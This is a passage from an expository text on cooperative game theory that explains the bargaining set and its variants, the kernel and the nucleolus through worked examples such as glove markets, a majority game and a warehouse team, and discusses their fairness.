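- At (0.75, 0.25, 0), neither partner can ask for more and still offer player 3 as much as 0.25, while the other can pay player 3 exactly 0.25 and lose nothing.

The last of these divisions is the only stable one. Player 1 gets three times as much as player 2 because player 1's alternative is better, but player 2's alternative still limits the difference. *Bargaining set of a reinsurance market* uses the same example with payoffs a hundred times as large, and suggests that (75, 25, 0) would probably be the final agreement once proposed, since either partner can counter any objection by the other.

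If all three players form the grand coalition instead, a similar calculation gives (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). Player 1 would rather be in a pair and get 3/4, but the bargaining set does not determine whether a pair or the grand coalition will form.

### Credible threats

The core excludes any division that some coalition can improve on, whatever might happen next. The bargaining set allows for the possibility that a player who leaves an agreement for a new partner may lose that partner to the player left behind, so a threat counts only if its target cannot neutralise it.

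Nobody has an objection to a division in the core, so the bargaining set contains the core. The bargaining set is also never empty. Davis and Maschler proved this for the grand coalition, and Bezalel Peleg extended the result to every coalition structure. Even when the core is empty, a group can therefore find an agreement that meets the test. It can also check that agreement without first settling on a whole standard of behaviour.

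Naumova recalls that the early papers considered a perhaps more natural test, in which whole groups make demands on one another, and showed that a stable division may not exist if any coalition can object against any other that shares no member with it. The majority game illustrates the problem. Suppose players 1 and 2 may object jointly against player 3, and his reply must leave out both of them. He then has no reply, so a stable division must give him nothing. The same holds for each of the others, so no division of the prize is stable.

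### How much remains undecided

The bargaining set does not narrow a large core. For the warehouse team, the bargaining set is the whole hexagon of core divisions. Solymosi (2002), in *The bargaining set of four-person balanced games*, proved that the bargaining set and the core coincide in every four-player game with a non-empty core, as was already known for three players.

Iñarra and colleagues note that with five players the bargaining set can be much larger than the core, and cite an example that Maschler published in 1976. The example is a market in which players 1 and 2 each own a litre of one ingredient, and players 3, 4 and 5 each own half a litre of another. A litre of each makes a product worth 1. Either player 1 or player 2 can earn 1 with any two of players 3, 4 and 5, and all five together can earn 1.5. The core contains only the division (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), in which the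 owners of the first ingredient get nothing because it is in oversupply.

The bargaining set also contains the equal split, at which everybody gets 0.3. Suppose player 3 objects against player 1 by joining players 2 and 4, keeping 0.35 and giving them 0.325 each. Player 1 can reply by joining players 4 and 5, giving player 4 the same 0.325 and player 5 the 0.3 from the equal split, and keeping 0.375. The other objections have similar replies.

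Someone who thinks the core gives players 1 and 2 too little may welcome this result. But the same argument works for every other division that gives players 1 and 2 equal shares and players 3, 4 and 5 equal shares. The bargaining set therefore runs from the core division to (0.75, 0.75, 0, 0, 0), where the owners of the scarce ingredient get nothing. This range is too wide to help the five traders much in choosing a price.

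The bargaining set is so permissive partly because the argument between two players stops after one reply. At the equal split in the majority game, suppose player 1 objects against player 3 by offering player 2 a payoff of 0.6. Player 3 replies with the same offer and keeps 0.4. But player 1 could then offer player 3 a payoff of 0.5 and break up that agreement. The reply is no more secure than the objection, but it is enough to protect the equal split.

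A reply can also succeed without stopping the objector from leaving. In an example by Davis and Maschler, players 1, 2 and 3 have formed a coalition worth 30 and get 10 each, while players 4 and 5 work alone and earn nothing. Players 1 and 4 could earn 40 together, players 2, 4 and 5 could earn 30, and players 3 and 5 could earn 20. Player 1 has a justified objection against player 2, and player 2 has one against player 3. Yet player 1 has none against player 3, because player 3 can answer any objection from player 1 by joining player 5. This counts as a reply even though player 1 could still leave with player 4 at the same time.

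### Objections by coalitions

Several later versions of the bargaining set change who may object and what counts as a reply. Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Cooperative games with uncertainty*, list Davis and Maschler's version and the one Andreu Mas-Colell proposed in 1989 as the two most widely used. In Mas-Colell's version, a coalition objects rather than an individual player. A coalition S objects to a division by proposing payoffs that make at least one of its members better off and none worse off. A different coalition T can counter if it can give the members it shares with S at least what S offered them, give its other members at least what they have now, and make at least one member strictly better off.

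This removes an oddity of the individual version, in which the same coalition with the same proposed payoffs may have a justified objection when one member leads it but not when another does. But replies become easier, because T may include the player who started the objection.

At (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) in the majority game, player 3 can object against player 1 by offering player 2 a payoff of 0.7 and keeping 0.3. In the individual version, player 1 cannot match the offer to player 2 without falling below 0.45. In Mas-Colell's version, player 1 can win over player 3 instead, for example by splitting the prize equally with him. Mas-Colell's bargaining set contains every imputation that gives each player less than 1/2, a large region compared with the single division in the individual version. This is because any two players who object have 1 to divide, so one of them gets at most 1/2, and the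 third player can offer that one more. *The Bargaining Set and Coalition Formation* (Shimomura, 2021) reports Mas-Colell's own remark that his set "can be quite large".

Mas-Colell designed his version for economies with a continuum of consumers, in which each individual is negligible, and there it contains exactly the allocations that competitive markets would produce. Anderson, Trockel and Zhou (1994), in *Nonconvergence of the Mas-Colell and Zhou Bargaining Sets*, showed that this result can be misleading about large but finite economies. They took two types of trader with different endowments of two goods and increased the number of traders of each type. As the economy grew, Mas-Colell's set came to include almost all the efficient divisions that treat traders of the same type alike and leave nobody worse off than without trade. The individual version does converge to the competitive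 outcome in the same example, so convergence can depend on whether each objection must name one player as its leader.

With transferable utility, Mas-Colell's set always contains at least one pre-imputation. If its members must be imputations, the set is still non-empty in every superadditive game. Peleg and Sudhölter (2005) showed that without transferable utility it can be empty even in a superadditive game.

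### Requiring a real conflict

Lin Zhou's version, from *A Refined Bargaining Set of an n-Person Game and Endogenous Coalition Formation*, keeps objections by coalitions but restricts the replies. The replying coalition must share at least one member with the objecting coalition, and each must have a member the other lacks. The objectors can no longer ignore a reply, because it takes away someone they need.

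Zhou also wanted to explain which coalitions form. Suppose two people could earn 1 together but are working separately and earning nothing. In the individual version this arrangement is stable, because players in different coalitions have no claims on each other. In Zhou's version the two can object jointly by sharing the 1, and nobody can counter the objection because no coalition overlaps with theirs in the required way. His bargaining set is therefore empty when they work separately and non-empty when they work together.

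With transferable utility, Zhou's set is non-empty for every coalition structure that earns the largest possible total, so it contains a division for the grand coalition whenever no partition of the players would earn more than v(N). Shimomura gives an example without transferable utility in which the set is empty for all coalition structures.

The restriction on replies can exclude divisions that look reasonable. In an example by Iñarra and colleagues, five players earn 5 together. The pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {3, 5} and {4, 5} can each earn 2.1, and any other coalition earns only what it could by splitting into these pairs and single players. Players 1 and 2 object to the equal split because it gives them 2 together and they could earn 2.1. In the individual version, player 3 can reply by forming a pair with player 4, who is not involved in the objection. Zhou's rule forbids this reply, and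 a coalition that included just one of players 1 and 2 would earn too little. The equal split therefore fails, while (1.05, 1.05, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97), in rounded figures, passes. Players 1 and 2 get more because neither has anyone else to pair with, whereas each of the other three can replace another in a pair by accepting less.

Zhou's rule makes little difference in the majority game, where any two different pairs overlap in the required way. Shimomura narrows the set further, to what he calls the steady bargaining set, by requiring that for each coalition that might object, a single coalition can answer all of its objections. In the majority game, this set contains only the divisions whose two largest shares are equal, from (1/2, 1/2, 0) to the equal split. If utility is transferable, it is non-empty for the grand coalition under the same condition as Zhou's set.

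### Testing the replies

Dutta, Ray and colleagues (1989), in *A consistent bargaining set*, addressed the complaint that counter-objections are not themselves tested. They modified Mas-Colell's version so that a counter-objection defeats an objection only if it can withstand further counter-objections, which must meet the same standard. The resulting set is no larger than Mas-Colell's and still contains the core.

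The extra scrutiny does not always help. In superadditive games with three players, the consistent bargaining set is the same as Mas-Colell's, so in the majority game it still contains (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). With four players it can be empty, even in a superadditive game with transferable utility. This happens only when the core is empty, which is when an alternative is most needed. Iñarra and colleagues add that in some games the consistent set includes divisions that give a player less than that player's stand-alone worth.

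The original version is therefore guaranteed to exist partly because its requirements for replies are loose. If every threat and every reply must be credible, some groups may have no stable division.

### Unanswered grievances

Maschler, Solan and Zamir, in *The bargaining set*, describe an objection roughly as a player's claim that "I deserve more than my suggested share", together with a demand that another player hand over part of theirs. On this reading, a division is fair if no player has an unanswered grievance against another. This is a modest but recognisable idea of fairness, in which each player may complain about a particular person, who then has a chance to respond.

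But both the complaint and the response rest on what players could earn in other coalitions. In the glove market, player 1 might say that player 3 did nothing to deserve the whole price. This is not an objection in Aumann and Maschler's sense, because player 1 cannot earn anything without player 3. If two players in the majority game form a pair, the third gets nothing and cannot object, although he may have the most to complain about.

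Two players with identical abilities can end up with different pay. Players 1 and 2 in the warehouse team contribute the same amount to every coalition, but (10, 16, 10) is in the bargaining set. Player 1 gets 6 pallets' pay less than player 2, but he has no objection for player 2 to answer. He could earn only 10 alone, and he and player 3 could earn only 16 together, compared with the 20 they get now.

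## The kernel

In the warehouse division (10, 16, 10), player 1 cannot object to player 2's higher pay. But player 1 would lose nothing by leaving player 2 and working alone, while player 2 would lose at least 6 by leaving player 1. Davis and Maschler (1965), in *The kernel of a cooperative game*, introduced a solution that accounts for such differences. Roughly, a division is in the kernel if the two players in every pair can threaten each other equally.

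### Maximum surplus

The maximum surplus of player i over player j at a division x is the largest excess among the coalitions that contain i but not j:

sᵢⱼ(x) = max e(S, x), over all coalitions S with i in S and j not in S.

This is the most that player i can gain by leaving player j, if he pays any new partners exactly what they get at x and keeps the rest. When it is negative, its size is the smallest loss he can take by leaving. At (10, 16, 10), s₁₂ is 0 and s₂₁ is −6.

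The pre-kernel is the set of pre-imputations at which

sᵢⱼ(x) = sⱼᵢ(x) for every pair of players i and j.

The kernel differs from it in two ways. Its members must be imputations, and a player who gets only his stand-alone worth is exempt from further demands. In the terminology of Maschler and Peleg (1966), in *A Characterization, Existence Proof and Dimension Bounds for the Kernel*, player i outweighs player j if

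sᵢⱼ(x) > sⱼᵢ(x) and xⱼ > v({j}).

The kernel is the set of imputations at which no player outweighs another. Player i can outweigh player j only if j's payoff exceeds v({j}), the amount j can earn alone. If j receives exactly v({j}), a threat to leave him cannot lower his payoff.

Suppose players 1 and 2 can earn 4 together, but player 3 gets in their way, so that all three together earn only 2. Every other coalition earns nothing. At (1, 1, 0), player 1's maximum surplus over player 3 is 2, while player 3's over player 1 is 0. The division is still in the kernel, because player 3 already gets only what he could earn alone. The pre-kernel requires the two surpluses to be equal even in that case, so its only division is (1.5, 1.5, −1), in which player 3 pays 1 to take part.

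The kernel and the pre-kernel can differ only if some player reduces what others earn. Maschler and colleagues showed that the two coincide in every superadditive game, and also under a weaker condition that concerns only single players joining a coalition.

Like the bargaining set, the kernel can apply to any coalition structure, with comparisons only between members of the same coalition. If players 1 and 2 form a pair in the majority game, the only balanced division is (1/2, 1/2, 0). If all three form one coalition, each player's maximum surplus over another equals the other's payoff, so only the equal split is balanced.

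The kernel can also measure unequal voting power. In the parliament with one party of 35 seats and five of 13, let the large party get L and each small party s, so that L + 5s = 1. The large party's best coalition without a given small party includes two others, and its excess is 1 − L − 2s = 3s. A small party's best coalition without the large one consists of four small parties, and its excess is 1 − 4s = L + s. These excesses are equal when L = 2s, so the large party gets 2/7 and each small party 1/7. The Shapley value gives the large party slightly more, 1/3.

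### Two left gloves and two right gloves

In the three-player glove market, player 3's maximum surplus over player 1 is x₁, and player 1's over player 3 is −x₁. These are equal only when x₁ is 0. By the same reasoning x₂ must be 0, so the kernel contains only (0, 0, 1).

Now add a second right glove. Players 1 and 2 each own a left glove, players 3 and 4 each own a right glove, and the four of them can make two pairs worth 1 each. Consider any division

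(t, t, 1 − t, 1 − t), with t from 0 to 1.

Any owner of a left glove and any owner of a right glove together get t + (1 − t) = 1, which is what they could earn as a pair. Their excess is 0, and no coalition has a larger one. Each player can still form such a pair when any one other player is excluded. Player 1, for example, can pair with player 4 if player 3 is excluded. All the maximum surpluses are therefore 0, and the kernel contains the whole segment. It contains nothing else, because balance requires owners of identical gloves to get the same amount.

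One end of the segment is (0, 0, 1, 1), where the owners of left gloves get nothing, even though both kinds of glove are equally plentiful and neither side can earn anything without the other. Player 1 can threaten to leave player 3 for player 4, but would gain nothing, because player 4 must also receive 1. Player 3 can threaten to leave player 1 for player 2, whose payoff is 0, but would also gain nothing, because player 3 already keeps the full value of a pair. Each comparison takes the payoffs of the other two players as given, so a one-sided split passes the test as long as everyone trades on the same terms.

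Pairwise balance thus gives two interchangeable players equal payoffs, but it can give two interchangeable groups unequal ones. The kernel as a whole is symmetric between the two groups, since it also contains (1, 1, 0, 0), but the players have to choose one division.

A four-player kernel cannot have a higher dimension than this segment. Maschler and Peleg proved that with n players, where n is at least 2, the dimension of the kernel is at most n − 2 − log₂(n − 1), with the logarithm rounded down. This bound is 1 for four players and 0 for three, so a three-player kernel can contain only isolated points. With ten players the kernel can have five dimensions, compared with nine for the set of imputations.

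### Reaching the kernel by transfers

Maschler proposed a way of finding a kernel division at a conference in Jerusalem in 1965, but could not prove that it always worked. Stearns (1968), in *Convergent transfer schemes for N-person games*, supplied the proof. Meinhardt (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus*, sets out the procedure, which starts from any imputation:

1. Calculate the maximum surplus of each player over each other player.
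2. Find the pair with the greatest imbalance, that is, the largest difference sᵢⱼ − sⱼᵢ.
3. Transfer half of this difference from player j to player i, or less if that would leave j with less than v({j}).
4. Repeat until the differences are zero or small enough to ignore.

Half the difference is the right amount because each unit transferred lowers sᵢⱼ by one and raises sⱼᵢ by one.

For the warehouse team, start from the equal split:

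| Division | s₁₂ | s₂₁ | s₁₃ | s₃₁ | s₂₃ | s₃₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 12, 12) | −2 | −2 | 2 | −8 | 2 | −8 |
| (17, 12, 7) | −7 | −2 | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| (14.5, 14.5, 7) | −4.5 | −4.5 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Player 1 could gain 2 by working with player 2 alone, whereas player 3 would lose 8 by leaving player 1. The difference is 10, so player 3 gives player 1 half of that, the pay for 5 pallets. Starting with players 2 and 3, who were equally far out of balance, would lead to the same final division. Player 1 now has more than player 2 and would lose 5 more if they parted, so player 1 gives player 2 half of that, the pay for 2.5 pallets. Every pair is then in balance.

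This is the only division in the team's kernel. Players 1 and 2 must get the same amount. As that amount rises, their claims against player 3 weaken and his claims against them strengthen, so the claims can balance at only one division. It is close to the Shapley value of (14.67, 14.67, 6.67).

The warehouse team needs only two transfers, but in general the transfers may go on forever, getting smaller and smaller. Stearns's proof also requires that infinitely many of them correct the largest imbalance that exists when they are made.

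Where the procedure ends can depend on where it starts. Four glove owners who start at (0, 0, 1, 1) stay there, since no pair is out of balance. If the price of a left glove rose slightly for everybody, they would not return to that division, because the new price would be just as balanced. Kalai, Maschler and Owen (1975), in *Asymptotic stability and other properties of trajectories and transfer sequences*, proved that only the nucleolus can be stable, meaning that such transfers lead back to it after any small disturbance. It is stable only if it is an isolated point of the solution set.

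### Equal treatment and a test for every pair

The argument that the kernel is fair begins with two players, i and j, who contribute equally to every coalition. Suppose i gets less than j. Replacing j with i in any coalition that contains j but not i leaves the coalition's worth unchanged but lowers its members' total payoff, so its excess rises. Player i's maximum surplus over j is therefore larger than j's over i, by the difference in their payoffs. The kernel thus excludes (10, 16, 10) for the warehouse team and the discriminatory divisions of the majority game.

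Maschler and Peleg extended the result to unequal players. They call player k more desirable than player l if k adds at least as much as l to every coalition that contains neither of them. In every kernel division, k then gets at least as much as l. This guarantees only the order of their shares, so a player who adds much more than another may get only a little more, or the same.

The other attraction is that anyone can check a proposed division one pair of players at a time. Serrano and Shimomura (2001) point out in *A Comparison of the Average Prekernel and the Prekernel* that an arbitrator imposing such a solution on a society only needs to check that it holds for every pair. Ten players form 45 pairs, and a player with a grievance can name the player who should pay and the coalition that supports the claim. Finding the best coalition may still take a lot of work, because with ten players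 each maximum surplus is the largest of 256 excesses.

The kernel always exists, and it lies inside the bargaining set, so its divisions also withstand every objection. But its inventors were cautious about using it as a prediction. Davis and Maschler gave an example in which its prediction "seems frustrating". Maschler and Peleg were not convinced by arguments that players would prefer kernel divisions to others in the bargaining set, and thought the kernel represented at most a very restrictive type of negotiation.

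### Comparing gains across people

Maschler and Peleg added that the kernel reflects a certain balance of power if payoffs are in units of utility that we can compare between people. Critics of the kernel object to its reliance on this comparison. At the balanced warehouse division, players 1 and 3 would each lose the pay for 3 pallets if they parted. If player 1 is rich and player 3 is poor, the same loss may matter much more to player 3, and it is then unclear in what sense their threats are equal.

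The work of Maschler and colleagues on the geometry of the kernel gives a partial reply. If a kernel division is also in the core, and we hold every payoff fixed except those of two players, the core allows these two a range of divisions, and the kernel division is the midpoint of that range. In the warehouse, if player 2 gets 14.5, players 1 and 3 have 21.5 to share, and the core lets player 3 have anything from 4 to 10. The midpoint is 7. If we count each pallet's pay as two units of utility to player 3, his range becomes 8 to 20, and the midpoint, 14, is still the pay for 7 pallets. The choice of units therefore doesn't affect the division, and we can find the midpoint without knowing whose loss hurts more.

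This reply depends on the core. Serrano (1997), in *Reinterpreting the kernel*, gave one that does not. For any two players, treat the sum of their current payoffs as a pie. Each player's threat point is the most he could keep by working without the other and paying his partners their current payoffs. The condition sᵢⱼ = sⱼᵢ then amounts to

xᵢ = threatᵢ + ½ (xᵢ + xⱼ − threatᵢ − threatⱼ).

In the kernel, any two players divide their combined payoff so that each gets his threat point plus half of what remains. Iñarra and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players 1 and 2 can earn 4 together, players 1 and 3 can earn 3, players 2 and 3 can earn 2, and all three can earn 6. Nobody earns anything alone, and the kernel is (3, 2, 1). Players 1 and 2 have 5 between them. Player 1 could work with player 3 instead, pay him 1 and keep 2, so his threat point is 2. Player 2 could do the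 same and keep 1, so his is 1. That leaves 2 to split equally, which gives them 3 and 2.

When the core is empty, two players may have to share a shortfall. In another example, the three pairs can earn 20, 30 and 40, but all three players together can earn only 42, and the kernel is (4, 14, 24). Players 1 and 2 have 18 between them, but their threat points are 6 and 16, so each gets 2 less than his threat point. They cannot both carry out their threats, because each needs player 3 as a partner.

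John Nash's solution to two-person bargaining also splits the remainder equally when money is freely transferable. In the first example, the equal split maximizes the product of the two players' gains over their threat points. Doubling one player's utility scale doubles this product at every division, so the best division stays the same. This is why Serrano's version of the kernel doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's.

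Serrano also built a bargaining model that leads to the kernel. In each period, two randomly chosen players can renegotiate their own payoffs while everyone else's stay the same. Serrano and Shimomura spell out the steps in a closely related model, in which one player makes an offer. If the other refuses, the current division usually stands, but sometimes he can carry out his threat, and the proposer gets what is left. At (3, 2, 1), a carried-out threat gives player 1 either 2 or 4, depending on whose threat it is, so on average he would get the 3 he already has. Player 2 would also average what he already has, so neither can expect to gain by renegotiating. The result requires that players care only about present payoffs or that each be one of many representatives of a large group.

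The equal split is also an assumption, since one player in a pair may be the better negotiator. Iñarra and colleagues mention the asymmetric kernels that Orshan and Sudhölter proposed in 2012, which don't require an equal split.

Serrano's reply defends the kernel well as an account of bargaining, but less well as a standard of fairness. If balance means only that neither of two players can improve on the current terms, it gives the poor worker no reason to regard those terms as just. The claim that the two players' complaints are equally strong still depends on the assumption that equal sums of money matter equally to both.

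The kernel also loses some of its advantages when utility is not transferable. The condition for balance then weights each player's surplus by the rate at which the pair can trade one player's utility for the other's. Serrano and Shimomura acknowledge that often no division meets this condition for every pair. They study a weaker version, introduced by Orshan and Zarzuelo, which requires only that each player's weighted differences with all the others add up to zero. Divisions that meet this weaker condition exist much more generally, and they coincide with the pre-kernel when utility is transferable.

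The kernel can even fail to treat identical people equally. Iñarra and colleagues consider two people with the same tastes who must agree on how to divide two dollars. Each values a cent beyond the first dollar four times as much as a cent within it. The kernel contains the equal split, but also the two divisions that give one person about $1.38 and the other about $0.62.

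## The nucleolus

In the market with two left and two right gloves, the kernel does not determine the price of a glove. Schmeidler (1969), in *The nucleolus of a characteristic function game*, introduced the nucleolus, which selects a single division from the kernel. In this market, it selects the equal division (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

The kernel compares two players at a time, while the nucleolus compares the complaints of all coalitions at once. Sudhölter and Peleg (1998) write in *Nucleoli as maximizers of collective satisfaction functions* that Schmeidler was the first to use equity to justify a solution for games with transferable utility.

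### Ranking the complaints

Take a division x, calculate the excess of every coalition other than N, and arrange these excesses from largest to smallest:

θ(x) = (θ₁(x), θ₂(x), …, θₘ(x)), with θ₁(x) ≥ θ₂(x) ≥ … ≥ θₘ(x) and m = 2ⁿ − 2.

One list is lexicographically less than another if it has the smaller number at the first place where they differ, as a dictionary orders two words by the first letter in which they differ. The nucleolus is the imputation whose list is lexicographically least. The pre-nucleolus has the same definition, with pre-imputations in place of imputations.

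Here are the lists for two divisions of the warehouse team's pay:

| Division | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (14, 15, 7) | −3 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −5 | −6 |
| (14.5, 14.5, 7) | −3 | −3 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −5.5 | −5.5 |

The second division ranks ahead because the third number in its list is −4.5, which is less than the −4 in the first list. The fourth number is larger in the second list, but this doesn't affect the result.

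Sudhölter and Peleg quote an interpretation by Maschler, in which the players ask an arbitrator to divide v(N). The arbitrator treats each coalition's excess as a measure of its dissatisfaction and first makes the largest excess as small as possible. If several divisions achieve this, he tells the most dissatisfied coalitions that he has done what he can for them, and turns to the next largest excess.

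The nucleolus and the pre-nucleolus are the same in every superadditive game. They differ in the earlier example where player 3 hinders the other two. There, the nucleolus is (1, 1, 0) and the pre-nucleolus is (1.5, 1.5, −1).

### Existence, uniqueness and continuity

The nucleolus exists whenever the game has any imputations, that is, when v(N) is at least the sum of the stand-alone worths. The imputations then form a compact set, which is bounded and includes its own edges. The largest excess changes continuously with x, so it reaches a minimum on this set. The imputations that minimize it form another compact set, on which we can minimize the second-largest excess, and so on down the list. Iñarra and colleagues prove existence this way. The set of pre-imputations is unbounded, but the same argument works once we discard those whose largest excess is greater than that of some chosen division.

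There is also only one nucleolus. Suppose two different imputations x and y both had the least list, and consider the division halfway between them. Each coalition's excess there is the average of its excesses at x and y, so it can equal the largest number on the list only if both of those excesses do. If x and y gave the largest excess to different coalitions, fewer coalitions would have that excess at the halfway point. Its list would then be smaller than the least list, which is impossible, so the same coalitions must have the largest excess at x and y. Repeating the argument with each smaller number shows that every coalition has the same excess at both. This includes coalitions of one player, so each player gets the same amount in x and y, and the two divisions are the same.

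For example, the divisions (14, 15, 7) and (15, 14, 7) have identical lists of excesses. But player 1 has the third-largest excess in the first division and player 2 has it in the second, so the average of the two divisions, (14.5, 14.5, 7), has a better list than either.

The nucleolus varies continuously with the worths, so a small error in estimating them cannot make anyone's share jump. If players 1 and 2 could move 27 pallets without player 3, rather than 26, the nucleolus would change from (14.5, 14.5, 7) to (14.75, 14.75, 6.5). *Monotonicity and Weighted Prenucleoli* (Calleja, Llerena and Sudhölter, 2020) proves continuity for the pre-nucleolus and a large family of variants. Garrido-Merchán counts existence and continuity among the advantages of the Shapley value over the core, and the nucleolus has both properties.

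### A sequence of linear programs

The usual way to find the nucleolus is to follow the arbitrator's reasoning with a sequence of linear programs, problems in which one minimizes a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Kopelowitz proposed such a sequence in 1967 as a way to compute the kernel, as Benedek, Fliege and Nguyen (2020), in *Finding and verifying the nucleolus of cooperative games*, recount. The first program is

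minimize ε, subject to x(N) = v(N) and v(S) − x(S) ≤ ε for every coalition S ≠ N.

For the nucleolus, as opposed to the pre-nucleolus, one also requires xᵢ ≥ v({i}) for every player. The next steps are:

1. Find the coalitions whose excess equals the minimum ε at every solution of the program, and fix their excesses at that number.
2. Minimize the largest excess among the remaining coalitions.
3. Repeat until only one division is left.

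For the warehouse team, two coalitions determine the result of the first program. The excess of {3} is 4 − x₃, and the excess of {1, 2} is 26 − (36 − x₃) = x₃ − 10. These add up to −6 whatever player 3 gets, so the larger is at least −3, and it equals −3 only when x₃ = 7. Players 1 and 2 then have 29 to share. No other excess is above −3 as long as players 1 and 2 each get at least 13, so the solutions form the segment from (13, 16, 7) to (16, 13, 7). This segment is the team's least core.

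The second program fixes the excesses of {3} and {1, 2} at −3. The excesses of players 1 and 2 are 10 − x₁ and 10 − x₂, which add up to −9, so the larger is at least −4.5. It equals −4.5 only when both players get 14.5. The pairs {1, 3} and {2, 3} then have lower excesses of −5.5, so the nucleolus is (14.5, 14.5, 7).

The first step of the procedure requires care because player 1 also has an excess of −3 at (13, 16, 7), but not at any other solution of the first program. Someone who found this solution first and also fixed player 1's excess would stop there and get the wrong answer.

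Solymosi (2019), in *Weighted nucleoli and dually essential coalitions*, notes that at most 2n − 2 coalitions determine the nucleolus of an n-player game, although identifying them takes as much work as finding the nucleolus. For the warehouse team, the four coalitions {3}, {1, 2}, {1} and {2} are enough to determine it. If players 1 and 3 could move 17 pallets together instead of 16, the Shapley value would change but the nucleolus would not.

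### Kohlberg's test

In 1971 Elon Kohlberg found a way to check whether a given division is the nucleolus without comparing it with every other division. The test uses balanced collections of coalitions. A collection is balanced if we can give its coalitions positive weights so that, for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1, as in Bondareva and Shapley's condition for the core.

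For any number α, collect all the coalitions other than N whose excess at x is at least α. Then x is the pre-nucleolus if and only if every nonempty collection formed this way is balanced. *Simplifying the Kohlberg Criterion on the Nucleolus* (Nguyen, 2016) sets out the version for the nucleolus, which is slightly easier to satisfy. When checking balance, one may also include the one-player coalition of any player who gets exactly their stand-alone worth, with a weight that can be zero.

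At (14.5, 14.5, 7), the warehouse team passes at every level:

| Excess at least | Coalitions | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | {3}, {1, 2} | 1 each |
| −4.5 | {3}, {1, 2}, {1}, {2} | 1 for {3}, 1/2 for each of the others |
| −5.5 | all six | 1/3 each |

Benedek and colleagues improved the test so that it never needs more than n − 1 checks, and here the first two are enough.

By contrast, (14, 15, 7) fails at −4, where the collection is {3}, {1, 2} and {1}. Player 2 belongs only to {1, 2}, so {1, 2} must have weight 1. This leaves weight 0 for {1}, but its weight must be positive.

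The test works because changing the division only moves payments between players, so the changes add up to zero. If a collection is balanced, the weighted changes in its coalitions' payments also add up to zero, so no coalition in it can gain unless another loses. If it is not balanced, some transfer helps at least one of its coalitions and harms none. At (14, 15, 7), a small payment from player 2 to player 1 does this. The nucleolus of a superadditive game is therefore the only division at which nobody can reduce one coalition's complaint without increasing another that is already at least as large.

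### The case for the nucleolus

This property lets the arbitrator answer any coalition that asks for more by pointing to another coalition that would get less as a result and has at least as much to complain about. He also needs no further rule to choose among several acceptable divisions, whereas he would need one with the core, the bargaining set or, in some games, the kernel.

When the core is not empty, it contains the nucleolus. Every division in the core has a largest excess of zero or less, and the nucleolus makes the largest excess as small as possible, so its largest excess cannot be positive. The Shapley value can lie outside a nonempty core, as it does in the three-player glove market, where the nucleolus is the core division (0, 0, 1).

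The nucleolus gives an answer even when the core is empty. It divides the prize equally in the majority game, and it agrees with the kernel in the six-party parliament. Maschler, Potters and Tijs (1992) quote Martin Shubik, who described the nucleolus as the core's "effective center" or, if the core is empty, its "latent" position. Other rules can also select a single division in the core, as the Shapley value does for the warehouse team, so this property does not distinguish the nucleolus.

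The strict priority for the largest complaint is also open to question. Maschler wrote, in a passage that Sudhölter and Peleg quote, "It is the lexicographic order that is hard to motivate." He asked whether a division is more stable when a few coalitions' complaints are as low as possible than when those complaints are slightly higher but many others are much lower.

The total of all complaints is the same at every pre-imputation, so the arbitrator cannot choose a division by minimizing it. For the warehouse team, the six excesses always add up to −26, and changing the division changes only how that total is spread among the coalitions.

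Sudhölter and Peleg used the Lorenz order, a standard tool for comparing inequality. One division is better than another in this order if, for every k, its k largest excesses add up to no more than the other's, and for some k they add up to less. They proved that no division is better than the pre-nucleolus by this test. The Shapley value can fail it. In a four-player game that is not superadditive, the Shapley value's two largest excesses are 8 and 5, and moving one unit from player 4 to player 3 changes them to 7 and 6 without increasing any of the other sums.

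However, the Lorenz order often doesn't decide between two allocations. The warehouse team's largest excess is lower at the nucleolus (−3) than at the Shapley value (−2.67), but the sum of its three largest excesses is lower at the Shapley value (−10.67) than at the nucleolus (−10.5), so the order ranks neither above the other. Choosing the nucleolus here requires the strict priority that Maschler found hard to justify.

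### Concern for the worst-off

This priority resembles the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged members of society. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of planning and decision-making methods, describes the related maximin criterion as maximizing the welfare of the worst-off individual or social class. Iñarra and colleagues interpret the nucleolus as an application of Rawls's idea to a society in which each coalition's welfare counts separately.

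The resemblance is closest when no coalition smaller than N can earn more than its members could earn separately. The largest excess then always belongs to a single player, the one who gains least from cooperating, so the nucleolus gives everyone the same gain. Their incomes can still differ, since a player who could earn 10 alone ends up with 10 more than a player who could earn nothing alone.

When smaller coalitions can earn something, the two ideas can lead to opposite transfers. Iñarra and colleagues use the earlier game in which the three pairs can earn 20, 30 and 40, and all three players 42. If the players are otherwise equally well off, a Rawlsian who wants the poorest person to have as much as possible will choose (14, 14, 14). But players 2 and 3 could earn 40 together and would get only 28, so they have an excess of 12. An arbitrator who puts the largest complaint first will take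 10 from player 1 and give it to player 3. The result is the nucleolus, (4, 14, 24), where every pair has an excess of 2.

The coalition with the largest complaint can include the player who is already paid the most. In the three-player glove market, the Shapley value (1/6, 1/6, 2/3) pays player 3 the most, but the coalitions with the largest complaint are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. To remove their complaints, the arbitrator has to take the remaining 1/6 from each of players 1 and 2 and give it to player 3.

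The nucleolus would give player 1 the same share if he were destitute, because his need does not affect any coalition's worth. *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (2026) also connects the nucleolus to bargaining power. It considers the nucleolus as a way of dividing the gains from pooling risks, and finds that equalizing coalitions' excesses concentrates the surplus on members whom no subgroup can easily replace.

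Rawls connected his difference principle with reciprocity among people who cooperate. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, defends a more personal form of reciprocity, which considers whether particular individuals are better or worse off than they could have been. An excess also compares what people get with what they could have had, but it does so for whole coalitions, and the alternative is always to leave and live on what the coalition can earn. Someone who defends the nucleolus as a fair division needs a separate argument that people are entitled to what their coalition could earn by leaving.

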